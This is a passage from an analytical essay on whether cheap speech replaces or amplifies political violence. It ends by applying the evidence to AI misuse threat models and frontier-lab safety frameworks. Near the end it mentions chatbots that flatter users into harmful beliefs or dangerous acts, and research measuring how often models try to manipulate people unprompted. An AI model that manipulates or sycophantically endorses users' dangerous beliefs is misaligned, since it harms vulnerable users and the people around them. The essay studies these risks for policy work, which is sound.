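Few people ever take part in political violence, so an average can miss them. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only the most hostile person in 10,000 ever attacks anyone. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.03 standard deviations, about as much as in the American feed experiment, the number of potential attackers would fall by about 11 per cent. If everyone's hostility rose by 0.24 standard deviations, the number would be two and a half times as high. A change too small for a survey to detect could therefore have a substantial effect on the number of attacks.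 This is one way to reconcile the many experiments that find no effect on attitudes with the studies that link Facebook and Twitter to hate crime.

But the calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If the most hostile people already have fixed views, the average could shift without any change in attacks. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Kalra's keenest users went looking for what the feed no longer showed them. Evidence from Russia suggests the opposite, since hate crimes rose after VKontakte arrived only in cities where nationalist sentiment was already strong. Hostility toward the other party may also be the wrong measure, because people can detest that party without ever considering violence. Stray and colleagues cite studies that link this hostility to political violence and others that find little connection.

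The opinions of people who will never attack anyone can still affect violence. A mob has to expect that onlookers will join in, or at least not interfere, and that neighbours will not testify afterwards. In Pakistan, respondents rated their neighbours' support for the mob at nearly twice their own. Some may have hidden their own support by attributing it to their neighbours. If respondents answered honestly, many people overestimate support for violence, and someone inclined to join an attack may be counting on approval he does not have. The corrections reduced perceived support among neighbours in both countries.

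Small changes in willingness to join can also determine whether a crowd forms. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. One will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see ninety-nine. All hundred end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, only the first person riots, even though the average willingness to riot has barely changed. All of these experiments surveyed people separately, so they cannot detect this effect.

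A better experiment would randomly choose whole districts to receive prompt corrections during a panic, then count attacks in police records. It would have to be enormous, because even at the rate IndiaSpend recorded in the first half of 2018, researchers could expect only about 0.1 kidnapping-rumour attacks in 1,000 typical Indian villages over six months. They would also have to withhold corrections from places where a mob might be about to form.

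## Parties, governments and armies that can choose between information and force

Researchers cannot study the people who organise violence through experiments on social media users. A party boss or a general decides how much to spend on messages and how much on armed men, and can move money between them when the cost of either changes. If cheaper speech replaces violence anywhere, it should do so in organisations like these. Researchers have studied such choices for decades, but seldom the choice between incitement and force. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, propaganda about a ruler's competence, ballot fraud and hijacking, so applying it to calls for violence requires further argument.

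### Hacking in place of bombing

Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), argued that cyber attacks are "making previously violent interactions less violent". An air force can disable radar stations through a network without bombing them and killing their crews. An intelligence agency can copy secret files without sending spies to bribe or threaten informants. Rebels can call thousands of supporters onto the streets over the internet instead of using violence to weaken the government. The Diplomat's *Cyber War* (2013) likened the argument to Kenneth Waltz's claim that the spread of nuclear weapons might prevent major wars. But Waltz expected nuclear states to avoid war because it would destroy them, while Rid expected soldiers, spies and rebels to achieve their aims with less violence.

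The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. The United States and Israel built it, and it may have helped dissuade Israeli leaders from bombing the plant. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence* (Egloff and Shires, 2021) describes a later case. In June 2019, after attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf and the shooting down of an American drone, US Cyber Command disabled the systems of a group that tracked shipping for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Donald Trump tweeted that he had stopped the alternative, a military strike, ten minutes beforehand because a general had told him it would kill 150 people.

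The cyber attack saved those 150 lives only if Trump would otherwise have let the strike go ahead. His stated reason for stopping it was the expected death toll, which did not depend on the cyber attack, so he might have called off the strike anyway. Rid's examples raise the same doubt. An agency that can easily copy files will probably copy far more than its spies ever stole, and much of the additional theft does not replace anything the spies would have done.

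Egloff and Shires sort cyber operations by their relation to force. In "substitution", a state hacks instead of using force. In "support", hacking makes force more effective, as when Israel reportedly used cyber tools to help bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, though they treat that report with caution. In "complement", hacking achieves something no other means could. Their example is NotPetya, Russian code that spread from Ukrainian tax software in 2017 and disrupted companies around the world. Economists would instead call the supporting operations complements, because making them cheaper can encourage the bombing they support.

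Hacking in support of strikes could reduce deaths, since better intelligence means fewer stray bombs. But Egloff and Shires point out that officials may find it easier to approve strikes that rarely fail, and so order more of them. This increase is the scale effect from the theory of the firm. If hacking cut the deaths per strike by 30 per cent and officials ordered 50 per cent more strikes, total deaths would rise by 5 per cent.

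The conclusion also depends on what counts as violence. *The better angels of our digital nature* (2021), by the same two scholars, counts serious harm to people's emotional lives and communities as violence, and so argues that cyber tools "relocate, rather than reduce" state violence. A Saudi dissident said that more than 30 influencers had told him the government was blackmailing them with material from their hacked phones. If only physical attacks count as violence, such blackmail may have displaced some of it. But digital surveillance probably helped Saudi agents kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, so the same tools can also support force.

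Egloff and Shires chose operations that took place and whose alternatives are at least partly public, and they present the result as a test of plausibility. Their selection leaves out operations that governments considered and rejected. Hacking did not replace force in two such cases. American officials dropped a plan to disable Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion because they were unsure of the consequences. In 2011 they decided against a cyber attack on Libya's air defences, partly because the tools might not be ready in time.

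### Whether states trade one for the other

In *Fighting in Cyberspace*, Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024) compared the cyber operations and conventional military campaigns of rival states from 2000 to 2010 and found that, with a few exceptions, states used the two independently. They explain why in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022). Hackers need a long time to find a weakness in a network, which makes it hard to coordinate their work with an offensive. The two tools also serve different purposes, since hacking is good for stealing secrets or swaying opinion, but a state that wants its neighbour's land still has to send troops.

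Kostyuk and Gartzke did find an indirect link. Countries with more internet access engaged in more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict, a pattern they call "indirect substitution". They argue that modern economies draw more of their wealth from information and less from land, so states have more reason to hack and less reason to invade. The rise in hacking and the fall in war would then have the same cause, though it could look as if one had replaced the other. If they are right, making hacking easier would not by itself prevent any wars.

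Their data end in 2010, the year Stuxnet became public, when few states had much ability to attack through networks. The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. Before the invasion, a senior American official suggested that Russia might choose a cyber and disinformation campaign instead. Hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites in January 2022 and disrupted the country's largest commercial bank in February, but they did little lasting damage, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Kostyuk and Gartzke think the Kremlin turned to invasion after cyber operations failed to get it what it wanted. If so, when an easier substitute for force works badly, it may only delay violence.

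Hacking has also had little visible effect on fighting already under way. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) compares cyber attacks with battlefield violence in Ukraine and Syria. The Syrian data cover 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. In both wars, hackers seemed to work in a "bubble", disengaged from events on the ground. This is evidence against the view that cyber attacks replace or amplify much violence. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke had predicted that cyber conflict would assist force more often than replace it.

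### Rulers who persuade instead of terrorising

The case for substitution is stronger for governments that want to control their own people. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones that manipulate information. The new dictators try to convince the public that they are competent, and they buy off or censor the educated minority who know better.

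*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) formally models a ruler's choice between information and force. Citizens cannot directly observe whether their ruler is competent, so they judge by their living standards, state propaganda and what the informed elite says in independent media. They overthrow a ruler they think is incompetent. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite, or police to put down an uprising. If enough citizens believe the propaganda, there is no uprising. Information and force are substitutes in the model because each can keep the ruler in power.

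An earlier version, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, finds that censorship and buying off the elite are substitutes, since a ruler doesn't need to censor critics he has paid off. Both complement propaganda, probably because people more readily believe propaganda that nobody contradicts. An incompetent ruler can survive this way as long as economic shocks are not too large, and his reputation may even improve while living standards fall.

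Guriev and Treisman support the theory with a new dataset on how autocrats keep control, which shows a decline in violence and more effort to conceal repression. They also use the Gallup World Poll to compare the opinions of more and less educated people. More educated people tend to rate their government more favourably than others do in democracies but less favourably under authoritarian rule, where they also notice censorship more. This is what the theory predicts if propaganda convinces the general public but not the elite.

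However, if rulers hide their repression better, records of violence will show a decline even if the real amount has not changed. Much else also changed over the decades of the decline, including education and trade, and the Cold War ended. Being able to spread propaganda easily does not guarantee restraint, since Nazi Germany had both Goebbels's propaganda and Himmler's police.

*Propaganda and Repression* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2024) points to Russia, where Vladimir Putin's government had long relied mainly on manipulating information but "doubled down on both tools of authoritarian control" after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. This does not establish that force and propaganda are complements, because the war also increased the danger to the regime, and a ruler in greater danger has reason to use more of both. They would be complements if, for example, jailing the loudest critics made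 the remaining audience easier to persuade, as it may. To learn whether easier propaganda reduces repression, one would need a case in which propaganda became easier or harder to produce while the danger stayed the same.

### Internet access and killing in Syria

Censorship also has a drawback for rulers, because people who are afraid to speak do not reveal what they think. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) examines this problem in the Syrian civil war, where the government controlled internet access. Internet access helps the opposition organise, but it also lets the state spy on the opposition and find particular people. Gohdes therefore expected more targeted killing where the internet worked and more indiscriminate killing where it did not.

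Gohdes used software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government into targeted and untargeted ones. As she expected, a larger share of killings was targeted where internet access was better. In preliminary figures (Gohdes 2014), the share was about one in four in provinces with full access and fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

These shares do not show how many people internet access saved or killed. Suppose the government killed 100 people in a province with full access, 25 of them targeted, and a shutdown cut the targeted share to one in ten. The total could stay at 100, with 10 targeted killings, or rise to 250, with 25. Gohdes found that shutdowns coincided with significantly more state violence, especially where the opposition was challenging government forces. But the government decided when to cut the internet, and it may have done so because it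 was about to attack.

Either way, information helped the government choose its victims and did not replace force. This is closer to what Egloff and Shires call "support". Armies face a similar choice in wars between states. Kostyuk and Dainotti report that in the Russia–Ukraine war, internet disruption is more likely during mobile offensives. When the front is static, both sides have more reason to keep the internet running, for coordination, intelligence or deception.

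### Election observers in Ghana

Party activists in Ghana cheat in elections by stuffing ballot boxes and by hiring thugs, known as "macho men", to frighten voters and steal the boxes. One of the two main parties set up a fund for activists injured in campaigns. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, used the 2012 election to study what parties do when cheating becomes riskier.

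The researchers worked with a coalition of civic groups that sends trained observers to polling stations, and chose at random which stations would have one all day. They also randomly assigned each of 60 constituencies to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 per cent of its sampled stations. If parties moved their cheating to stations without observers, those stations should have had more of it in constituencies where a larger share of stations was observed.

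Observers reduced cheating at the polling stations they monitored. Intimidation occurred at 5 per cent of observed stations and 12 per cent of the others. Turnout was about 4.5 percentage points lower at observed stations, which suggests ballot stuffing at the others, since there is no obvious reason observers would deter honest voters. Recorded turnout exceeded 100 per cent at about 4 per cent of stations.

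In constituencies that either party could win, intimidation moved to unobserved stations. Compared with when observers covered 30 per cent of the sample, intimidation at those stations was 24.3 percentage points more common when they covered half and 9.8 points more common when they covered 80 per cent. In party strongholds, intimidation at unobserved stations was 11 to 12 points less common where there were more observers. Fraud may have moved between stations in the strongholds, but the evidence is weak.

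Asunka and colleagues think this is because fraud and violence need different conditions. Moving fraud to another station requires cooperative officials there, whom a party can find more easily in its stronghold. Violence requires only a few thugs, but a party that uses it in its stronghold frightens its own voters. In competitive constituencies as a whole, more observers meant less fraud but no less intimidation.

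On their account, the increase in intimidation at each unobserved station should have been largest where observers covered 80 per cent of stations, because displaced intimidation could move to fewer stations. Instead, it was less than half the increase at 50 per cent coverage. The individual estimates are rough, because the researchers had data on intimidation from only 514 unobserved stations, which they divided by level of coverage and type of constituency.

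The experiment shows that party activists can move their efforts within a single day. It is weaker evidence that one tactic replaces another, because observers made both fraud and intimidation riskier at the same stations. The measure of intimidation also included harassment without physical attack. The experiment did not measure speech, although the paper notes that hate speech on local radio had led to clashes in some Ghanaian elections.

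### Metal detectors and hijackings

Researchers first measured this kind of displacement in terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, which made hijacking much harder. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a model that let the number of each type of attack depend on earlier numbers of every type. Hijackings and attacks involving diplomats fell after the detectors were installed, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

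In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. This fits the idea that terrorists respond to the difficulty and risk of an attack, because a treaty alone does not make it harder to carry a gun onto a plane.

The evidence is limited and old. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, describes a review of five studies, which found that airport security reduced hijackings by about six per period. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so their findings are far from independent. Public Safety Canada reports almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and says only that metal detectors may have displaced attacks.

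Still, the result shows that armed groups switched to other kinds of attack when one kind became too difficult or risky, as Iraqi insurgents did when mobile phones made roadside bombs riskier. The counts include only attacks, so a switch to propaganda would have reduced the total. If other attacks replaced the lost ones one for one, no such switch took place. Propaganda cannot supply hostages to a group that wants to exchange them for prisoners.

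### Keeping people passive and making them act

The substitution in Guriev and Treisman's model does not carry over to incitement. A ruler can replace police with television propaganda when both serve to prevent a revolt, but incitement is meant to get some of its audience to commit violence. A campaign of posts intended to provoke attacks on a minority would fail if it led to fewer attacks.

Pacifying propaganda can replace only the force a ruler would otherwise use against the people who believe it. Myanmar's army, for instance, addressed much of its propaganda to the Buddhist majority and used force against the Rohingya. Propaganda that kept the majority content might have spared them some repression while making it easier to attack the Rohingya. The same propaganda could therefore substitute for violence against one group and complement violence against another.

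| Message | What the audience is meant to do | Likely effect on violence |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler is competent | Not revolt | Less force against the audience |
| Rival voters will suffer if they vote | Stay at home | Less force against those voters, if they believe it |
| The army is right to attack a minority | Not object | More force against the minority |
| March against the government | Protest peacefully | Less rebel violence, if marching works |
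| Attack the minority | Attack | More violence |

The fourth row is Rid's example of rebels who organise online. Like inciters, they use messages to make people act, but the action is peaceful and can replace an armed campaign. A call to burn down a refugee hostel cannot replace violence in this way, because the arson is what it is meant to cause.

Threats are harder to classify as substitutes or complements because they have two audiences. A video warning a minority not to vote may keep its members at home, which can replace violence against them. But the speaker's supporters also see the video, and some may take it as permission to attack.

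An organisation can also incite other people to commit violence for it. A party that once paid thugs may find it cheaper and safer to stir up a crowd. A study of the party's own men would miss the crowd's attacks. Egloff and Shires deliberately leave out non-state groups, and Kostyuk and Gartzke studied only states, so neither study would detect this.

### A Ghanaian party with cheaper messages

In the formula for one actor's choice, s(σ − ε), the effect of cheaper messages on violence depends heavily on whether messages pacify or incite. Suppose that a party in one of Ghana's competitive constituencies spends a fifth of its intimidation budget on messages and the rest on macho men (s = 0.2), and that messages are a moderately good replacement for macho men (σ = 1). Asunka and colleagues assume that a party aims for a fixed amount of manipulation in each constituency, so it does no more when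 manipulation gets cheaper (ε = 0). If messages become 10 per cent cheaper, violence falls by 0.2 × (1 − 0) × 10 = 2 per cent.

This assumes that the messages only frighten rival voters. If they also incite the party's supporters, some people may do for nothing what the party used to pay macho men to do, so force becomes cheaper too. With two inputs, the combined effect is

change in violence = s(σ − ε) × change in cost of messages − [sσ + (1 − s)ε] × change in cost of force

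If the cost of force falls by 5 per cent, violence falls by 1 per cent instead of 2. If it falls by 10 per cent, the same fall as in the cost of messages, the party has no reason to change its mix of messages and force, and violence does not fall.

The assumption of a fixed aim is also doubtful. In the competitive constituencies, observers reduced fraud without increasing intimidation overall, so the parties seem to have settled for less manipulation when it became riskier. They would presumably attempt more if it became cheaper, especially if their rivals did the same. If ε is 0.5 and the cost of force falls by 5 per cent, violence rises by 2 per cent. The values of s, σ and ε in this example are invented, and none of these studies measured them for a real party. Measuring them would require data on a party's spending on messages and hired men, before and after messages became cheaper.

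## What the evidence implies for AI misuse threat models

A party like the Ghanaian one in that example could now get much of its propaganda from a language model at almost no cost. So could a militia, a foreign intelligence service or one angry person with a phone. The companies that build these models and the governments that regulate them try to anticipate misuse by writing threat models, which set out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step a technology makes easier. For incitement, one step leads from a message to an attack, and most published frameworks cover only the steps before it.

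### How current frameworks treat manipulation

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers. The definition mentions harms to democratic processes and fundamental rights but not physical attacks.

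A company could still bring them in. Signatories also have to look for other risks, such as violent, hateful and radicalising content, and then set out the pathways by which a risk could turn into harm. The chapter's list of factors that can raise a risk includes the motives of possible misusers and the vulnerability of the society around them, which comes close to the audience and context in Benesch's framework.

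Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One of these, which Google calls exploratory, concerns manipulation. A model reaches it if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and so make severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. That wording fits a chatbot that manipulates its own user better than it fits a model that writes a rumour for someone to paste into a village WhatsApp group, where the readers never interact with the model.

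Google argues against very costly protection for such models, partly because the harm would unfold slowly and society can defend itself. Neither reason holds everywhere. At Rainpada, the crowd gathered within an hour or two, and the main social defence was a distant police station.

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four main risk categories. When it dropped the category in April 2025, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning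 and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a RAND Europe researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Hate radio in Rwanda shows that incitement can plausibly lead to mass killing, and deaths cannot be remedied. Measurement is the main obstacle, because no test of a model predicts attacks. Incitement could count as "net new" even though the Rwandan station needed only transmitters and presenters, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not have produced it for the same cost or in the hands of the same people. A model that let five people do the work of a radio station would therefore meet this test.

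OpenAI (2026) brought manipulation back into its documents with a second framework, published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes harmful manipulation as influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks the framework covers, but not of this one, and sets no risk levels for it. It prefers to monitor use after release. There is a good argument for this, because a message's effect depends on the audience and the place, and a laboratory cannot reproduce conditions in a frightened village.

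The same document's definition of systemic risk includes the possibility that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. By BOOM's count, mobs in India killed 33 people in 69 separate attacks over kidnapping rumours in 18 months. A panic could kill hundreds this way without any one incident coming near 50 deaths, so the wording suits a chemical attack much better than a series of lynchings.

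Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but has no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic assesses manipulation in a separate compliance framework, according to *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Its *Usage Policy* addresses incitement more directly, forbidding customers to incite violent extremism or hateful behaviour, promote intimidation, or run fake accounts that mislead people about who is speaking.

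That ban works like the crime of incitement, because a customer breaks it whether or not anybody acts on the message. Anthropic can therefore enforce it without a theory of how speech leads to violence, though it would need one to decide how much effort to devote to incitement compared with, say, fraud. A usage policy binds only people who use the model through the company or its partners. Google notes that people who obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove its safeguards.

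### The chain from cost to violence

The missing step fits into a simple chain:

change in violence = fall in production cost × response of exposure to cost × response of violence to exposure

Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing incitement by 90 per cent, but people see only 5 per cent more of it. If violence rises by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in exposure, it rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1 per cent, or one more attack a year in a country that has 100 political attacks. Dividing the 1 per cent rise in violence by the 90 per cent fall in cost gives a cross-price elasticity of about −0.01, so incitement and violence would be complements, but very weak ones.

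These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect exposure to respond weakly. Suppose that writing a message is a tenth of the cost of getting it in front of people, and the rest is accounts, advertising and volunteers. If the cost of writing falls by 90 per cent, the total falls by only 9 per cent. If exposure grows by a little over half a per cent for each 1 per cent fall in total cost, it grows by about 5 per cent.

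The result changes a great deal if AI also makes distribution cheaper, for example by running the accounts. Responsiveness is the same throughout the table except where noted.

| What changes | Exposure | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing becomes 90 per cent cheaper | +5% | +1% |
| Writing and distribution both become 90 per cent cheaper | about 3.5 times as high | +29% |
| Writing becomes 90 per cent cheaper, and violence rises 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of exposure | +5% | +5% |
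| Writing becomes 90 per cent cheaper, and violence falls 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of exposure | +5% | −1% |

The figure in the second row is probably too high, because readers have limited attention. It still shows that a threat model should give more weight to easier distribution than to easier text production.

People might also share the extra posts. But at the weak rate of sharing that Kalra estimated, this would turn a 5 per cent rise into a rise of only about 6 per cent, even if all exposure came from users' sharing.

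The response of violence to exposure is the hardest number to find. The fall in attacks after Germany's law on hateful posts suggests that it is positive there, though the study gives no value for it. An average would also hide differences between places. Suppose attacks are spread evenly over ten districts, and violence rises by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in exposure in one district but does not respond in the other nine. The average response is 0.2, as in the first row, but a 5 per cent rise in exposure increases attacks in that one district by 10 per cent. VKontakte produced roughly this pattern in Russian cities.

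A 1 per cent rise in attacks would be almost impossible to detect. If attacks occur independently, a researcher comparing two periods would need about 80,000 attacks in each to distinguish such a rise from chance. Germany's log of anti-refugee incidents contains 3,335 incidents. A lack of visible change since language models became common therefore cannot show that AI has had no effect, though it is evidence against a very large one.

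### Which link AI changes

AI could increase the volume of incitement, translate it into more languages, tailor it to each reader, or argue with people one at a time. Volume is the easiest of these to observe. Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI tools, while the articles stayed about as persuasive as before. Production clearly became cheaper for the site's owners, but the study does not show that many more people read the articles or that any reader did anything as a result.

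Felix Simon and Sacha Altay doubt that more misleading material would do much more harm, because people already have more of it available than they want and each new post has to compete for attention with everything else online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research, lends them some support. It notes that putting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. AI companies that investigated covert campaigns on their own services found little evidence that people shared the material widely, and only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated.

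If that share is right, a tenfold increase in AI-made material, with nothing else changed, would raise the total by 9 per cent. But checkers may fail to recognise much of what AI produces. A company can also see what a customer generates more easily than where it ends up, particularly if the customer pastes it into private groups. The figure also covers all misleading content, of which incitement is a small part, and some incitement, like the slogans on Koo, makes no factual claim for checkers to flag.

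Translation should help outsiders most. The politicians and broadcasters who spread hatred in Kenya in 2007 already spoke their listeners' languages, and some used codes that a translation system might miss. A foreign agency trying to stir up trouble in a country it barely knows gains much more from translation. So do platforms, which are outsiders nearly everywhere, as Facebook was in Ethiopia. Cheap translation might therefore help moderators more than inciters, provided that companies pay for moderation in small markets.

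Tailoring messages to individuals has had less effect than many people feared. Some studies reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that personalised messages shifted opinion by about 3 percentage points more than general ones, while others found small effects or none. Tailored calls to violence also lack one advantage of public ones, which let readers see how many others approve.

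The evidence on one-to-one persuasion is stronger. In the largest experiment the review lists, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion on policy issues with 76,977 participants. Conversations with a model shifted views by about 12 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points, so larger models are likely to be more persuasive. In a smaller experiment, people moved 17 points on trivia questions after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 after talking to another person.

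AI-written text is about as persuasive as human-written text. In one experiment, AI-written text on policy issues moved opinion by 9 points and human-written text by 8. In another, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by about 21 points and real covert propaganda by 23. A model that writes posts therefore mainly makes incitement cheaper, while a model that holds conversations may also make each contact more effective.

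Both kinds of experiment measured agreement with a statement. People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, but they may spend years in prison if they join an attack. The review lists this among the reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory, along with people's exposure to competing views. Suppose a chatbot persuaded an extra 12 users in every 100 that attacks on a minority were justified, and that one in 10,000 of those persuaded went on to attack. This almost certainly overstates the chatbot's effect. At the same rates, a human recruiter who talked to 1,000 people would produce about 0.01 attackers, and a model that talked to a million would produce 12.

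Few people would choose to talk at length with a chatbot that preaches hatred, so it would be far from reaching a million users. But those who did talk to it would probably be the most receptive, like the users in Kalra's experiment who sought out toxic posts.

A model could also contribute to violence when nobody is using it to incite. Chatbots trained to please users can end up agreeing with whatever the user already believes, and the review cites studies in which such products reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts. If a lonely man tells such a chatbot that his neighbours are plotting against him, and it agrees, nobody has planned the message and there is no campaign for a company to detect. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure how often models try to manipulate people, which matters most when nobody has asked them to, as well as how well they succeed. Its study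 randomly assigned participants to explicit steering by a model, steering that was not explicit, or a comparison without AI, and measured both attitudes and behaviour.

### Southport and the images in India

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. False posts gave the killer an invented name and described him as a Muslim asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The next evening a crowd attacked the town's mosque. Riots spread to other towns and to Belfast over the following week, and rioters tried to set fire to hotels that housed asylum seekers. Alongside the rumour, far-right accounts circulated AI-made images, including some of threatening Muslim men.

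Nobody knows how much the images added. The rumour was a name and a sentence or two, which anyone could type in a minute. AI could hardly have made it easier to write, so easier production explains little of what happened. The murders also angered people directly, and that anger could have produced both the posts and the riots. The images might have mattered by holding attention for longer or making the threat feel closer. To find out, researchers would need the platforms' records of who saw the images and where, and would have to compare towns with similar tensions where the rumour had spread equally far.

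In India, Hindu nationalist accounts have posted AI-made images that sexualise Muslim women or show Muslim men as a danger to Hindus. The reach of these images gives some indication of exposure, but it does not connect them to particular attacks. Inciters in India's kidnapping panics also had little need for AI, since recycled pictures were enough.

Journalists disproved the kidnapping videos by finding the originals. AI may have made false content harder to disprove as well as cheaper to produce, because a generated picture has no original to find. A fact-checker can say that it looks artificial, but that is a weaker answer than showing viewers where it came from. OpenAI has backed laws and technical standards for recording where content came from, and such records would also help with old footage under a false caption. They help only if the app displays them, though, and the *International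 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that marking content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

### What to count and whom to watch

If speech displaces violence, a threat model that counts only injuries will mislead. For example, a party might send voters thousands of AI-generated threats and hire fewer thugs. Beatings would fall, but people who would have voted would stay at home. The model would record this as an improvement unless it also counted frightened voters, perhaps through turnout or surveys of intimidation.

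The actors to watch in that case are organisations that control both messaging and hired men, in contests where they want people to stay passive. A company that cuts off such a customer should expect it to spend the money elsewhere. With the values from the Ghanaian example, and before counting any incitement of supporters, a 10 per cent rise in the cost of messages would raise the party's own violence by about 2 per cent. This does not justify continuing to serve the party, but it is a reason to warn election observers and the police when cutting it off, so that they can watch the places where hired men might turn up.

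If speech amplifies violence, threat models should count attacks by people who may have no connection with the speaker. They should add up the harm over months, since a threshold for single incidents would miss it. Kenya's elections showed that the number of hateful posts is a poor guide to where attacks will happen. Better signs are an old conflict between groups, police who tolerate attacks, and a recent shock that people could spread a false story about, such as a murder or a missing child.

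If speech amplifies violence, small groups that are short of money also deserve more attention, because their ε is high in the single-actor formula. AI could let them attempt campaigns they could never have staffed, whereas an army that already has hundreds of propagandists gains little from free text.

Chatbots are right to refuse to write calls for attack whether speech mostly displaces violence or mostly amplifies it, because these calls cannot replace the violence they are meant to cause. Displacement might justify leniency toward private rage, since people who rage at a chatbot may leave their neighbours alone. The uncertainty about displacement also matters for threats and for propaganda that keeps people passive, because reducing such speech could lead to more use of force.

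Refusing too broadly also causes problems. Someone who monitors hate speech needs a model to translate it, and a peace worker may need to ask why a rumour is frightening people. A model that refuses anything containing a slur would turn both away, while someone organising violence could still get a warm, polite message that names a place and a time.

Tests of models could also measure attitudes more closely related to violence without inciting any. Most persuasion experiments measure views on policy. An evaluator could instead have participants talk with a model, then ask them the questions about mobs that Badrinathan and colleagues used, with the same precautions that Mjelva and colleagues took with rumours. The answers would still only measure attitudes, but these attitudes bear on whether neighbours will protect a victim or testify afterwards.

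### Calming uses

AI's persuasive ability, which worries regulators, can also reduce belief in dangerous stories. In an experiment with 2,190 people, a short conversation with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. A kidnapping rumour is in some ways an easier target, because people believe it out of fear and it is seldom part of their identity. Speed may matter even more than persuasiveness. Journalists' corrections may come too late to stop an attack, whereas a model could draft a denial in several local languages within minutes of a police warning, though someone would still have to check that the rumour was false.

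Corrections face the same bottleneck as incitement. If a correction reduces support for a mob by 10 per cent among people who hear it, and only 5 per cent of a district hears it, average support falls by 0.5 per cent. Making corrections easier to produce does not solve this. Police denials did not prevent the killings at Rainpada. People also have to trust whoever delivers the correction, so an AI-drafted text may work better coming from a local teacher or council member than from an unknown account.

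Unlike inciters, platforms and phone companies control distribution, so they could show a verified correction to everyone in a district at once. They could also use language models to soften hateful posts, as Müller and Schwarz suggest, or to show calming posts like the ones about Kabir to more people. Any of these would be a strong test of the chain, because the company would know exactly how much exposure had changed. It could introduce the change in some districts before others and compare the number of attacks.

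A government could misuse the same tools to keep a majority content while it attacks a minority. Anyone who runs a campaign of this kind should disclose that they are behind it. Anthropic's policy already forbids customers to hide who is behind messages meant to influence public opinion, whatever the purpose. Disclosure may not weaken the campaign much, because if labels do not make AI-written manipulation less persuasive, they may not make an honest correction less persuasive either.
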